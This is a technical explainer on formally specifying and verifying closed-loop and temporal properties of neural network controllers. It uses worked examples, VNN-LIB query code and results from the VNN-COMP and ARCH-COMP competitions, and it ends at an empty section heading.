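# Specifying closed-loop and temporal properties of neural network controllers

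## Neural network controllers and the loop they work in

A neural network controller is a trained neural network that controls a physical system. Its input is a set of measurements, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and its output is a command, such as an acceleration. Each command changes the system, which changes the next input, so the controller and system form a closed loop. Most requirements on the controller concern what this loop does over time. For example, a car must never hit the one in front, or a drone must climb to its target height within five seconds and stay there. These requirements are usually called closed-loop properties, or temporal properties when the emphasis is on time. They have to be stated exactly before a tool can check them.

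These controllers are usually trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. In imitation, a network learns to copy a controller that already works. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a network for a simple car model that learned from a model predictive controller, which plans ahead at every step by solving an optimisation problem. In reinforcement learning, the network tries out commands in a simulator, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The same report includes a spacecraft-docking controller trained this way. Neither method guarantees that the controller will behave as required. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, point out that rewards and demonstrations can lead to unsafe behaviour, and that neither is expressive enough to define a task that extends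 over time formally and concisely. These limitations motivate stating the requirement separately and checking the finished controller against it.

### The parts of the loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state, written x, is a list of numbers that describes it at one moment; for a car on a straight road these could be position, speed and acceleration. The dynamics of the plant are the equations for how the state changes:

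dx/dt = f(x, u)

Here dx/dt is the rate of change of the state and u is the command. In a neural network control system, the network computes u from the plant's state. Sasaki and colleagues consider feedforward networks, in which numbers pass through the layers in one direction and nothing carries over from one evaluation to the next, so the same input always produces the same command.

A digital controller reads the state, computes a command and holds that command constant until the next reading. This is called sample-and-hold. The time between readings is the control period, which is 0.1 s in the cruise-control problem below and 0.02 s for a controller that balances a pole on a cart. The plant's state keeps changing during each period, but the command is still based on the last reading.

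The states the loop passes through from one starting state form a trajectory. A requirement normally has to hold from many starting states, since nobody knows the exact position and speed at which the controller will take over. These starting states make up the initial set, which is often a box with one interval for each variable.

Disturbances can add more uncertainty while the loop runs. A disturbance is an influence on the plant that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind or a small error in the model. The person who writes the requirement states only its bounds. In the simple car model, the speed changes at the commanded rate plus an error w, which can be anywhere between −0.0001 and 0.0001. Abate, Althoff and colleagues, in *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, count a specification as satisfied only if it holds for every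 allowed sequence of disturbances. One starting state then has many possible trajectories, and the requirement covers all of them for a length of time called the horizon, which is 5 s in the cruise-control problem.

The reachable set at a given time contains every state the loop can be in at that time, across all starting states and disturbances. Abate and colleagues explain that, for all but the simplest dynamics, the exact reachable set cannot be computed, even over a short time. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and usually larger. If this larger set contains no collision states, neither does any trajectory inside it.

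### A loop small enough to compute by hand

Most of these ideas fit into an example with a single number as its state. The plant is

x(k+1) = x(k) + g·u(k), with gain g = 0.5,

where k counts the control steps and the gain is the factor by which a command moves the state. One can picture a plant that moves at exactly the commanded speed, dx/dt = u, with a controller that reads it every half second: a command held for 0.5 s shifts the state by 0.5·u.

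The controller is a network with two hidden neurons. Each applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). ReLU is among the commonest building blocks of neural networks, and it makes a network piecewise linear, which means that the input space divides into regions and the network follows one linear formula in each. The network here is

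N(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x).

For a positive x, the first term is zero and the second is x, so the output is −x. For a negative x, the first term is −x and the second is zero, so the output is also −x. The network therefore pushes the state towards zero with a force equal to its distance from zero. Starting from x = 1, the loop runs as follows.

| Step k | State x(k) | Command u(k) = N(x(k)) | Next state x(k+1) |
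|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.125 |

Every step halves the state, so x(k) = 0.5^k · x(0). If the initial set is [−1, 1], the reachable set is [−0.5, 0.5] after one step, [−0.25, 0.25] after two and [−0.125, 0.125] after three. The interval [−0.3, 0.3] is an over-approximation of the reachable set after two steps.

Suppose each step also adds an unknown disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. The reachable set is then [−0.6, 0.6] after one step, [−0.4, 0.4] after two and [−0.3, 0.3] after three. It keeps shrinking towards [−0.2, 0.2] but never gets smaller than that, because at a half-width of 0.2 the disturbance adds exactly as much as the halving removes. The property "the state settles at zero" therefore no longer holds, although the network is the same.

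### Claims about the network and claims about the loop

The statement "for every input between −1 and 1, the output lies between −1 and 1" is true of N, and checking it requires no knowledge of the plant. If the gain is 3 instead of 0.5, as if the controller read the state only every three seconds, the state goes from x = 1 to −2, then 4, then −8, and the swings keep growing without bound. The statement about the network is still true, but it is no longer useful because after one step the state lies outside the range of inputs it covers.

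An everyday example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and slows it down when it comes too close to the car in front. In Sasaki and colleagues' version, the network receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed, and it returns an acceleration command. A claim about the network alone might be that the command stays between −3 and 2 for all inputs in some stated range (the figures are illustrative). Sasaki and colleagues want to check a claim about the car on the road, that it will not collide with the lead car in the 5 s after the lead car suddenly slows down. They make this precise by requiring the gap to stay at or above a safe distance that grows with the car's speed.

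At a control period of 0.1 s, the network runs fifty times in those 5 s, and its earlier commands affect the distance and speed it receives each time. The car also responds with a delay. In the benchmark's equations, the command gradually moves the acceleration towards a new value, the acceleration changes the speed, and the speed changes the gap. The harm from a late command can therefore appear seconds afterwards.

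Neither claim implies the other. A network that always commands an acceleration of 2 respects the bound, but from the closest starting positions it lets the gap fall below the safe distance within the 5 s. A network that returns a command far outside the bound for some combination of speed and distance does no harm if the loop never reaches that combination.

A single-pass query concerns one evaluation of a network, such as whether any input in a given set can produce an output in another given set. Specialists call checking such queries open-loop verification, and use the term closed-loop verification when the network controls a dynamic system. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a tool description that makes this distinction. It gives the correct classification of noisy images as an example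 of open-loop verification, and a car keeping a safe distance over some time horizon as an example of closed-loop verification.

### The two competitions

Researchers have organised separate yearly competitions for verifying neural networks in isolation and in a closed loop. VNN-COMP, the competition for networks in isolation, began in 2020, and its organisers presented the results of the seventh edition in Lisbon in July 2026. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks are ONNX files (Open Neural Network Exchange, a common format for trained networks), and the properties are written in VNN-LIB, a standard query language for such networks. The ONNX files used in these tasks contain no equations for a plant.

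ARCH-COMP, a self-described friendly competition, has run since 2017 alongside a workshop on applied verification for continuous and hybrid systems. Hybrid systems combine smooth motion with sudden switches, as in a heating system with a thermostat. ARCH's *2026 Edition* lists the latest workshop as an online meeting on 3 June 2026. Participants choose the problems together and tune their own tools for each problem, and the reports survey what the tools can do without ranking them. One category is Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems (AINNCS). Sasaki and colleagues describe it as complementary to VNN-COMP, which focuses on open-loop specifications of neural networks, while AINNCS focuses on the closed-loop behaviour of dynamical systems that contain them.

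Including the loop makes verification harder, and the networks are therefore much smaller. The AINNCS controllers of 2026 have no more than a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, while the largest network at VNN-COMP has 138 million parameters. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the repeated interaction between network and plant is part of the difficulty, since most of the tools failed on the cart-pole benchmark, which has a very short control period. The two competitions overlap slightly, because VNN-COMP 2026 also included a few tasks from control engineering. One concerned the stability of a drone's controller, and its proposers had already turned the question about the loop into a question about a network.

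Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, present the first edition of AINNCS, which had three tools (NNV, Sherlock and Verisig) and five benchmarks. No tool produced results on all five. Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*, list four tools and seven benchmarks. The suite had grown to twelve benchmarks by the 2024 edition, described by Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, and has stayed at that number. The eighth edition, in 2026, had four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. None of these took part in 2019, but that edition already included the cruise-control problem, with the same braking lead car and over the same 5 s. The organisers kept the 2025 benchmarks for 2026 because several remain open and a stable suite makes progress visible. Comparison has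 also become fairer, since all tools have run on the same hardware from 2023 on, whereas the first participants used their own machines.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

A tool that checks a property returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means the tool has proved that the property holds for every trajectory that starts in the initial set, under every allowed disturbance, up to the horizon. This verdict applies to the model's equations, so if a real car brakes less sharply than its model, verifying the model proves little about the car.

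A property is falsified when at least one trajectory violates it. In the undisturbed example, the run from x = 1 to 0.125 falsifies the property "after three steps the state is at most 0.1". Because one such run is enough, CORA first simulates random runs to look for a violation. If it finds none, it attempts a proof, since no number of satisfying runs can prove the property when the initial set contains infinitely many states. If it does find a violating run, it confirms the run with a set-based computation, because ordinary simulation contains numerical error.

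Unknown means that the tool could not decide whether the property holds. It may have run out of time, which Abate and colleagues name as the typical reason, or its over-approximation may have been too coarse. Suppose the property is that the small loop's state lies between −0.3 and 0.3 after two steps. The property holds, because the reachable set is [−0.25, 0.25]. A tool that computes the enclosure [−0.35, 0.35] cannot confirm the property, because part of the enclosure lies outside the permitted range. It cannot refute the property either, because no actual trajectory leaves the permitted range at that step.

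VNN-COMP uses the same three outcomes for single networks and penalizes wrong answers heavily. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown result earns none, and an incorrect result loses 150 points.

A result of "unknown" therefore means only that the tool's attempt did not settle the question about the loop. One of the 2026 benchmarks is a double pendulum, two linked rods that a controller must keep within given limits. For one of the benchmark's two controllers, CORA returned "unknown" after about 6 s. CROWN-Reach verified the same controller in 67 s by splitting the initial set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach took almost 14 minutes with 72 pieces.

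## What an input–output query can say, and where a feedback loop exceeds it

VNN-LIB, the query language of VNN-COMP, began as a language for single-pass queries. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version that covers feedforward networks. A query in this version can bound a single command of a controller, but it cannot describe how the plant responds to that command. Version 2.0, released in December 2025, can describe a loop for a fixed number of steps, with one copy of the network for each step.

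### A query in VNN-LIB 1.0

The small network from the previous section, N(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), has one input and one output. In VNN-LIB 1.0 their names are X_0 and Y_0. The following query tests the claim that every input between −1 and 1 gives an output between −1 and 1:

```
; the input lies between -1 and 1
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))

; the output lies outside that range
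(assert (or (< Y_0 -1.0) (> Y_0 1.0)))
```

Each assertion is a condition written with the operator first, so `(<= X_0 1.0)` means X_0 ≤ 1. Lines that start with a semicolon are comments. The program that answers the query, called a solver, has to determine whether any input makes all the assertions true at once. If such an input exists, the query is satisfiable and the solver returns "sat" with that input. Otherwise, the query is unsatisfiable and the solver returns "unsat".

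The answer here is "unsat". The network computes −x, so any input between −1 and 1 gives an output in the same range, and the last assertion cannot be true. The strict inequality matters because N(1) is exactly −1, so if the last assertion used `<=` instead of `<`, the input 1 would satisfy the query.

### Why the query describes the violation

The last assertion describes the opposite of the desired property. Demarchi and colleagues define a property as a statement about all inputs: for every x in a set Π of permitted inputs, the output N(x) lies in a set Σ of safe outputs. A solver searches for a single input, and a single input cannot prove a statement about all of them. It can refute one, however, because

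The property "for all x in Π, N(x) is in Σ" is false exactly when some x in Π has N(x) outside Σ.

The query therefore contains the second statement. If the solver proves that no such x exists, the property holds. Under the competition rules given in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), each specification defines a counterexample, and "unsat" means that the property is proven. Anyone can check a "sat" answer by running the network on the input that comes with it. At VNN-COMP 2026 the organisers did this with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files.

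Negation turns "and" into "or", so an output that must be at least −1 and at most 1 is unsafe if it is below −1 or above 1. An image classifier must score the correct class higher than every other class, so the violation has one alternative for each wrong class. The specifications at VNN-COMP 2025 were disjunctions of conjunctions, for inputs as well as outputs, meaning that they listed one or more cases, each a set of conditions that must all hold. This form can describe an input set made of several boxes, or several separate regions of unsafe outputs.

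The convention is easy to get wrong. Demarchi and colleagues illustrate the language with a cruise-control network that should keep its commanded acceleration between −3 and 1, and their formula describes that safe range. Under the competition's reading, the same formula would test whether the network ever gives an acceptable command, which is a much weaker claim. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, criticise version 1.0 for lacking a formal semantics, which is an exact rule for turning a query into a mathematical problem. They also note that version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so solvers implemented incompatible variants of the language.

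### One network, two plants

A bound on the command does not make the loop safe, and the small loop from the previous section shows that no other statement about the network alone can do so either. Its plant is x(k+1) = x(k) + g·u(k), and the command is u(k) = −x(k), so

x(k+1) = (1 − g)·x(k).

Every step multiplies the state by 1 − g. The table shows what happens from x = 1 for four values of the gain.

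| Gain g | Factor 1 − g | First four states | Does the loop stay in [−1, 1]? | Answer to the query above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Yes | unsat |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | Yes | unsat |
| 2 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | Yes | unsat |
| 3 | −2 | 1, −2, 4, −8 | No | unsat |

The last column never changes because the query depends only on the network, which is the same in every row. No statement about N alone, even a complete description of it, can be true exactly when the loop stays in [−1, 1]. Such a statement would have to be true for g = 0.5 and false for g = 3, but its truth value can't differ between the two cases because N is the same in both.

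Both loops have the plant dx/dt = u and differ only in the control period, which is 0.5 s in one and 3 s in the other. The state shrinks towards zero if the period is less than 2 s and grows without limit if it is longer. The ONNX file does not contain the control period.

A single evaluation of the network can be enough if the query includes the plant. For every x in [−1, 1], the next state x + g·N(x) lies in [−1, 1] when g is 0.5 but can lie outside when g is 3. This is a one-step condition, a type covered in a later section. It combines an input and an output in one expression, which is difficult in version 1.0. The LinearizeNN benchmark, whose description Ladner and colleagues reproduce, required a similar comparison for an aircraft-taxiing controller. Its proposers changed the network to allow this, adding a connection that carries the inputs through to the output and a layer that does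 the arithmetic.

### What else the query leaves out

The variables in a single-pass query describe one evaluation of the network, so the query cannot express "within ten seconds", "from then on", or that one evaluation comes before another.

An input–output query also cannot describe the plant between two readings, and checking the state only at the readings can miss a collision. Suppose an obstacle occupies the range from −0.5 to 0.5 and the small loop runs with a period of 3 s. The controller reads the states 1, −2, 4 and −8, all outside the obstacle. But the plant moves continuously, so it passes through the obstacle on its way from 1 to −2, and again during every later period.

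Disturbances raise a similar problem. A query can include sensor noise by allowing a range of inputs. But a gust of wind acts on the plant and affects the network's input only at the next reading, which is outside the query.

Finally, some requirements mix "for all" with "there exists". Suppose each step of the loop with g = 0.5 adds a disturbance w between −0.1 and 0.1, and the goal is to be between −0.2 and 0.2 after one step. The next state is 0.5·x + w. From any starting state between −0.6 and 0.6, some disturbance leads to the goal. Only from the states between −0.2 and 0.2 does every disturbance lead there. An engineer might want to know whether any starting state in a given region guarantees success:

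there is an x such that, for all w, 0.5·x + w lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

A solver that searches for values of x and w together would find values that happen to work together, which does not prove a property that mixes "for all" and "there exists". Negating the query does not help, because the negated statement also mixes the two quantifiers. Version 2.0 has the same limit because its assertions contain no quantifiers.

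### The ACAS Xu benchmark

The best-known single-pass benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, even though avoiding collisions is a closed-loop property. The benchmark consists of 45 networks that issue turn advisories. Ladner and colleagues describe each network as having 300 neurons in six layers. Each has five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest output. Of the benchmark's ten properties, the first four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 queries.

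The original attempts to answer these queries took between seconds and days, and some did not finish. At VNN-COMP 2026, three tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) answered all 186 queries with a limit of 116 s per query. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47.

These answers do not show whether the aircraft will collide, because each proof covers the advisory at a single moment, while a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft fly between them. A violation does not mean the aircraft will collide either, because they may never get into that situation, or the next advisory may correct the mistake in time.

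In words, the requirement is that the distance between the aircraft must never fall below some limit. Stating it formally requires equations for the flight of both aircraft, the time between advisories, and an assumption about what the other aircraft does. The 186 queries contain none of these. The number of cases also grows quickly once the loop is closed. With five possible advisories at each step, there are 9,765,625 possible sequences of ten advisories.

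### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Daggitt (2025) announced version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard on 14 December 2025, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. For feedback loops, the most important change is that a query can declare several networks and relate their inputs and outputs to each other. Before this, people who needed several networks merged them into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is no longer the one that runs in the finished product, and that the solver cannot detect when two parts of it are the same network, so it cannot reuse results from one part for the other.

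In version 2.0, a query can mark a network as `equal-to` an earlier one, meaning both declarations refer to the same model file. The weaker mark `isomorphic-to` is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. A query can also refer to values inside a network, and a network can have more than one input or output.

Every variable now has a type, such as `float32` for 32-bit floating-point numbers or the special type `real`. Computers round their results, but many solvers treat networks as if they computed with exact real numbers. An author who declares variables as `real` explicitly permits this simplification and accepts that rounding may make the solver's result wrong.

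The new version also has a formal semantics. Given the model files, a query is satisfiable if some values of the networks' inputs make all the assertions true. The models determine everything else, including the outputs. Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs, to check that the definitions fit together.

### Three steps of the loop in one query

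Unrolling means writing out a fixed number of control steps as one formula, with one copy of the network for each step. For three steps of the small loop with g = 0.5, the network declarations look like this, after an opening line with the version number:

```
(declare-network N0
  (declare-input  X0 real [1,1])
  (declare-output U0 real [1,1]))

(declare-network N1
  (equal-to N0)
  (declare-input  X1 real [1,1])
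  (declare-output U1 real [1,1]))

(declare-network N2
  (equal-to N0)
  (declare-input  X2 real [1,1])
  (declare-output U2 real [1,1]))
```

X0, X1 and X2 are the states that the controller reads at steps 0, 1 and 2, and U0, U1 and U2 are its commands. Each variable has one row and one column, written `[1,1]`, so `X0[0,0]` is the only entry of X0. N1 and N2 must both refer to N0. N2 cannot refer to N1 because the standard forbids references to a network that has its own `equal-to` mark, which also rules out circular definitions.

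The next assertions give the initial set and connect the copies through the plant's equation:

```
; the loop starts anywhere between -1 and 1
(assert (>= X0[0,0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X0[0,0] 1.0))

; next state = state + 0.5 * command
(assert (== X1[0,0] (+ X0[0,0] (* 0.5 U0[0,0]))))
(assert (== X2[0,0] (+ X1[0,0] (* 0.5 U1[0,0]))))
```

The solver treats X1 and X2 as free inputs, like X0, and the two equations restrict them to values that the loop can produce. The state after the third step has no variable of its own because it isn't an input to any network, so it must be written in the query as X2 + 0.5·U2.

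What remains is the property in negated form. Take first the safety property that the state stays between −1 and 1 at all three steps. It fails if the state is outside the range at any one of them, so the negation is a single list of alternatives:

```
(assert (or
  (< X1[0,0] -1.0)  (> X1[0,0] 1.0)
  (< X2[0,0] -1.0)  (> X2[0,0] 1.0)
  (< (+ X2[0,0] (* 0.5 U2[0,0])) -1.0)
  (> (+ X2[0,0] (* 0.5 U2[0,0])) 1.0)))
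```

The answer is "unsat", so the loop is safe for three steps. If the gain is 3 instead of 0.5 throughout, the answer is "sat", for example with X0 = 1, X1 = −2 and X2 = 4. Unlike the single-pass query, this one distinguishes the two loops.

Now take the property that the state is in the goal range from −0.2 to 0.2 at one of the three steps or more. This fails only if the state misses the goal every time, so there has to be a separate assertion for each step:

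```
(assert (or (< X1[0,0] -0.2) (> X1[0,0] 0.2)))
(assert (or (< X2[0,0] -0.2) (> X2[0,0] 0.2)))
(assert (or
  (< (+ X2[0,0] (* 0.5 U2[0,0])) -0.2)
  (> (+ X2[0,0] (* 0.5 U2[0,0])) 0.2)))
```

These assertions replace the safety assertion in the query. The answer is again "unsat", because after three steps the state is between −0.125 and 0.125. With two steps the query would be satisfiable, since the run starting at 1 goes to 0.5 and then 0.25, missing the goal both times.

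The two negations produce different numbers of cases for a solver that first rewrites a query as a disjunction of conjunctions, the form used at VNN-COMP 2025. The safety query already has this form, with two cases per step. The goal query has a choice between "too low" and "too high" at every step, so three steps give 2³ = 8 cases and fifty steps give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The version 2.0 grammar permits "and" and "or" in any arrangement, so whoever writes the query does not have to write these cases out, but a solver still needs some way of avoiding them.

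### Plants that the language cannot describe

The small loop is convenient because its plant uses only addition and multiplication. The published grammar contains addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, "and", and "or", but not sine or cosine, which many plants need. Two of the AINNCS benchmarks are examples. The equations for TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight, include the sine of the weight's angle. The position of the unicycle, the simple car model mentioned earlier, changes with the sine and cosine of its heading.

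If VNN-LIB can't express a calculation, the query's author can move it into a model file. The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf at VNN-COMP did this because VNN-LIB had no trigonometric functions. Its network predicts a solution and then uses sines and cosines to compute how far the prediction violates the physical constraints. In VNN-LIB 2.0, one could similarly declare the plant as a second network that takes a state and a command and returns the next state. The query would then depend on a hand-built model file, and readers could no longer see the plant's equations in the query.

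Differential equations are a deeper problem, because the language can only express a formula for the next state. Some plants have an exact one. In JuliaReach's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, the car's acceleration γ follows the commanded acceleration a with a delay:

dγ/dt = −2γ + 2a − 0.0001·v²

The last term is a small resistance that grows with the square of the speed v. Without it, the acceleration after a control period of 0.1 s would be about 0.819·γ + 0.181·a, which is easy to write in VNN-LIB. With it, the acceleration depends on a speed that changes during the same period, so the simple formula no longer applies. The difficulty is this dependence rather than the squaring, since v² can be written as v times v. The query's author would have to approximate the next state, bound the error, and include that error as a disturbance. Even then, the query would describe the plant only at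 the readings.

### Quantities without a variable

Including a disturbance leads to another difficulty. In VNN-LIB 2.0, every variable is an input of a network, an output, or a value inside one. A disturbance is none of these. The only way to get a variable for it is to declare a network that serves no other purpose:

```
(declare-network Noise
  (declare-input  W real [1,3])
  (declare-output V real [1,3]))
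```

The model file for this network could copy its input to its output. The query would limit the three entries of W to between −0.1 and 0.1 and add one of them to the state at each step.

The same applies to any part of the plant's state that the controller does not read. The cruise-control network, for example, does not receive either car's acceleration, although both accelerations affect what happens next. If their starting values are fixed numbers, the query can express later values in terms of earlier commands, as it does for the third state of the small loop. But the grammar cannot name such an expression, so each step has to repeat the previous step's expressions. If an expression uses the previous one twice, as squaring does, its length doubles with each step. Dummy networks avoid this too, but they require more declarations unrelated to the controller.

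The number types also conflict, because a controller calculates with floating-point numbers while the plant's state is a real quantity. VNN-LIB 2.0 does not allow a calculation to mix types, and a query that uses `real` has to use it everywhere. The query's author must therefore either model the network in exact real arithmetic or model the plant in floating-point arithmetic.

Rounding also makes it harder to check counterexamples. A violating run of the small loop must satisfy X1 = X0 + 0.5·U0, where U0 is the network's output. At VNN-COMP 2026, conditions on inputs had to hold exactly, but the organisers gave full points for errors of up to 0.0001 in conditions on outputs. The equation for X1 involves both an input and an output, so neither rule clearly covers it.

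### The number of copies

An unrolled query covers only the steps that its author has written out. The number of copies is the horizon divided by the control period:

- Cruise control: 5 s / 0.1 s = 50 copies
- Cart-pole: 10 s / 0.02 s = 500 copies

A script can easily generate the text, but the solver's work can grow much faster than the file. The network N follows one formula for positive inputs and another for negative inputs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations over three steps and about 10¹⁵ over fifty. Most of them may be impossible. With g = 0.5 the state never changes sign, so only two combinations can occur, whatever the number of steps. But the solver has to establish this, and real controllers have far more than two formulas. The `equal-to` mark helps because the solver can reuse results about one copy for the others.

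Ladner and colleagues do not describe any VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark that unrolls a control loop. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions of the language, and version 1.0 allows only one copy of a network, so none of them can require a second. The extended track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted for, had four that existed only in version 2.0, with 50 queries each. One concerns nonlinear adaptive cruise control, and two are variants of ACAS Xu called "isomorphic" and "monotonic". These two names suggest comparisons between networks or between inputs, rather than steps in time. The organisers had not yet received descriptions of the four benchmarks when they published their report. The cruise-control benchmark has a single network file, but its queries could still unroll the loop, since any number of copies can refer to the same file.

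Properties over several steps have drawn some interest outside the competition. The slides for *NN4SysBench*, a collection of verification problems from computer systems, include one such property under the heading "temporal specification". It involves a network that adjusts how fast a computer sends data, and the slides show this network running repeatedly, with a new measurement of the connection each time. VNN-COMP 2026 used eleven networks from the same project, which handle database lookups, database size estimates and video quality, but none that controls a sending rate.

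### Loops without a time limit

Some requirements have no time horizon, such as that a cruise controller should keep its distance however long the journey lasts. One could check such a requirement by unrolling the loop for one step, then two, then three, and so on. Provided that the solver can answer each query, this search eventually finds a violation if one is possible, but it never ends if the loop is safe. For a ReLU network and a linear plant, the solver can answer each query given enough time, because a fixed number of steps produces a finite number of cases, each of which is a set of linear inequalities.

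For the small loop with g = 0.5, checking one step is enough. Every state in [−1, 1] leads to a state in [−0.5, 0.5], so the loop can never leave [−1, 1]. But no algorithm can decide the question for all loops, even if the plant is trivial and there is only one starting state. The proof uses a two-counter machine, a very simple computer whose program is a numbered list of instructions and whose memory is two counters holding non-negative integers. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or jump to another instruction if the counter is zero. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that such machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it ever halts.

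A feedback loop can imitate any of these machines. The state consists of three numbers: the current instruction q and the counters c and d. The plant adds the command to the state, x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), and the network has to compute how each number changes. ReLU neurons can do this exactly:

- ReLU(1 − c) is 1 if the counter c is zero and 0 if it is a larger whole number.
- ReLU(q − i + 1) − 2·ReLU(q − i) + ReLU(q − i − 1) is 1 if the current instruction is number i and 0 if it is any other.
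- If a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1.

With these parts, the network can detect which instruction applies and whether the relevant counter is zero, and then output the right changes. Each control step carries out one instruction, and the loop reaches the halting instruction exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could decide whether an arbitrary loop of this kind ever reaches a given set of states could therefore also decide whether an arbitrary machine halts, which Minsky's result rules out.

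Adding an unlimited horizon to VNN-LIB would therefore allow queries that no solver is guaranteed to answer. Proofs over an unlimited horizon rely on an extra argument specific to the loop, such as the shrinking interval above, and no method can find one for every safe loop.

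## Fixing the system that the property is about

In the small loop, "the state stays between −1 and 1" is true if the controller reads the state every half second and false if it reads it every three seconds, so the property is neither true nor false until its author specifies the loop. Benchmark formulas have the same problem. In the Single Pendulum benchmark of ARCH-COMP 2026, a controller pushes a ball on a rod towards the upright position, and the angle from upright must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 s to 1 s. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified this property, and immrax falsified it. The results do not contradict each other, because immrax analysed a different loop.

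### The plant and its constants

The pendulum's angle θ obeys

d²θ/dt² = (g/L)·sin θ + (T − c·dθ/dt)/(m·L²)

where T is the torque that the network commands, m the mass of the ball, L the length of the rod, c the friction and g the strength of gravity. Sasaki and colleagues set m = L = 0.5, c = 0 and g = 1, so the equation becomes

d²θ/dt² = 2·sin θ + 8·T.

A reader could easily get two of these constants wrong. The description mentions friction, but c = 0 removes it. Gravity is 1 here, although the quadrotor benchmark in the same suite uses 9.81. Holding this pendulum still at an angle of 1 takes a torque of −0.21. With g = 9.81, it would take −2.06, so the task would be much harder for the same controller.

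### Scaling between the network and the plant

A network's raw output must often be shifted or scaled to get the command. TORA, the cart with the rotating weight, has three controllers. One uses the command u = f(x) − 10, where f(x) is the network's output, and the other two use u = 11·f(x). The unicycle's controller has two outputs, and the tool must subtract 20 from each.

Forgetting such a step changes the verdict. The first TORA controller must keep all four state variables between −2 and 2 for 20 s, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does. One of these variables is the weight's rotation speed, which changes at the rate u, and the controller holds u for 1 s at a time. Without the subtraction, u is 10 too large, and so is the speed after the first second. Since the correct speed is at least −2, the speed would be at least 8, and every trajectory would violate the property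 within a second.

The spacecraft-docking controller avoids this risk because its network includes the scaling as extra linear layers. The model file therefore contains the whole calculation from measurement to command.

### The control period

The control period can decide whether a loop is stable, as the small loop showed, and it also matters when comparing results. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the double pendulum controller called "less robust", while both tools and CORA falsified the one called "more robust". These verdicts do not show which controller is better, because the two have different tasks. The less robust controller has a period of 0.05 s and must keep the state between −1.7 and 2 for 1 s. The more robust one has a period of 0.02 s and must keep it between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 s.

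### Sample-and-hold or continuous feedback

The ARCH-COMP benchmarks prescribe sample-and-hold, but immrax supports only continuous feedback, in which the command follows the state at every instant. The tool's developers interpreted every benchmark as using continuous feedback.

The small loop shows how this can change a verdict. Its plant is dx/dt = u, and its network computes u = −x. Starting from x = 1, the two versions evolve as follows.

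| Time | Sample-and-hold, period 0.5 s | Continuous feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 s | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 1 s | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The property "after 1 s the state is at most 0.3" is true in the middle column and false in the last one. With sample-and-hold, the controller keeps pushing at full strength for half a second because its last reading was 1. The state therefore falls faster than with continuous feedback, where the push weakens as soon as the state starts to fall.

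The same effect probably explains the pendulum. Its angle starts as high as 1.175 and must be no more than 1 after 0.5 s, which is ten control periods. While the pendulum moves towards upright, the held torque is based on a slightly earlier reading, when the angle was larger. If the controller pushes harder at larger angles, the held torque is stronger than the one it would compute from the current angle, and the pendulum reaches the required range sooner. In immrax's simulation under continuous feedback, the pendulum started at the largest angle and outward speed and did not get below 1 in time.

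Holding the command between readings can also make the loop unstable. With a period of 3 s, the state of the small loop grows without limit, while under continuous feedback it shrinks from every starting state. A proof for one version therefore does not apply to the other, unless it allows for commands based on readings up to one period old.

Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, attribute differing results on the Single Pendulum and Attitude Control (a rotating rigid body) benchmarks to how immrax interpreted them. The 2026 evidence on Attitude Control is unclear because the results table lists immrax's result as falsified, while the text reports a successful verification. immrax verified the same properties as the other tools on cruise control, two of the TORA controllers and one navigation controller, but for a different closed loop.

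### Continuous or discrete time

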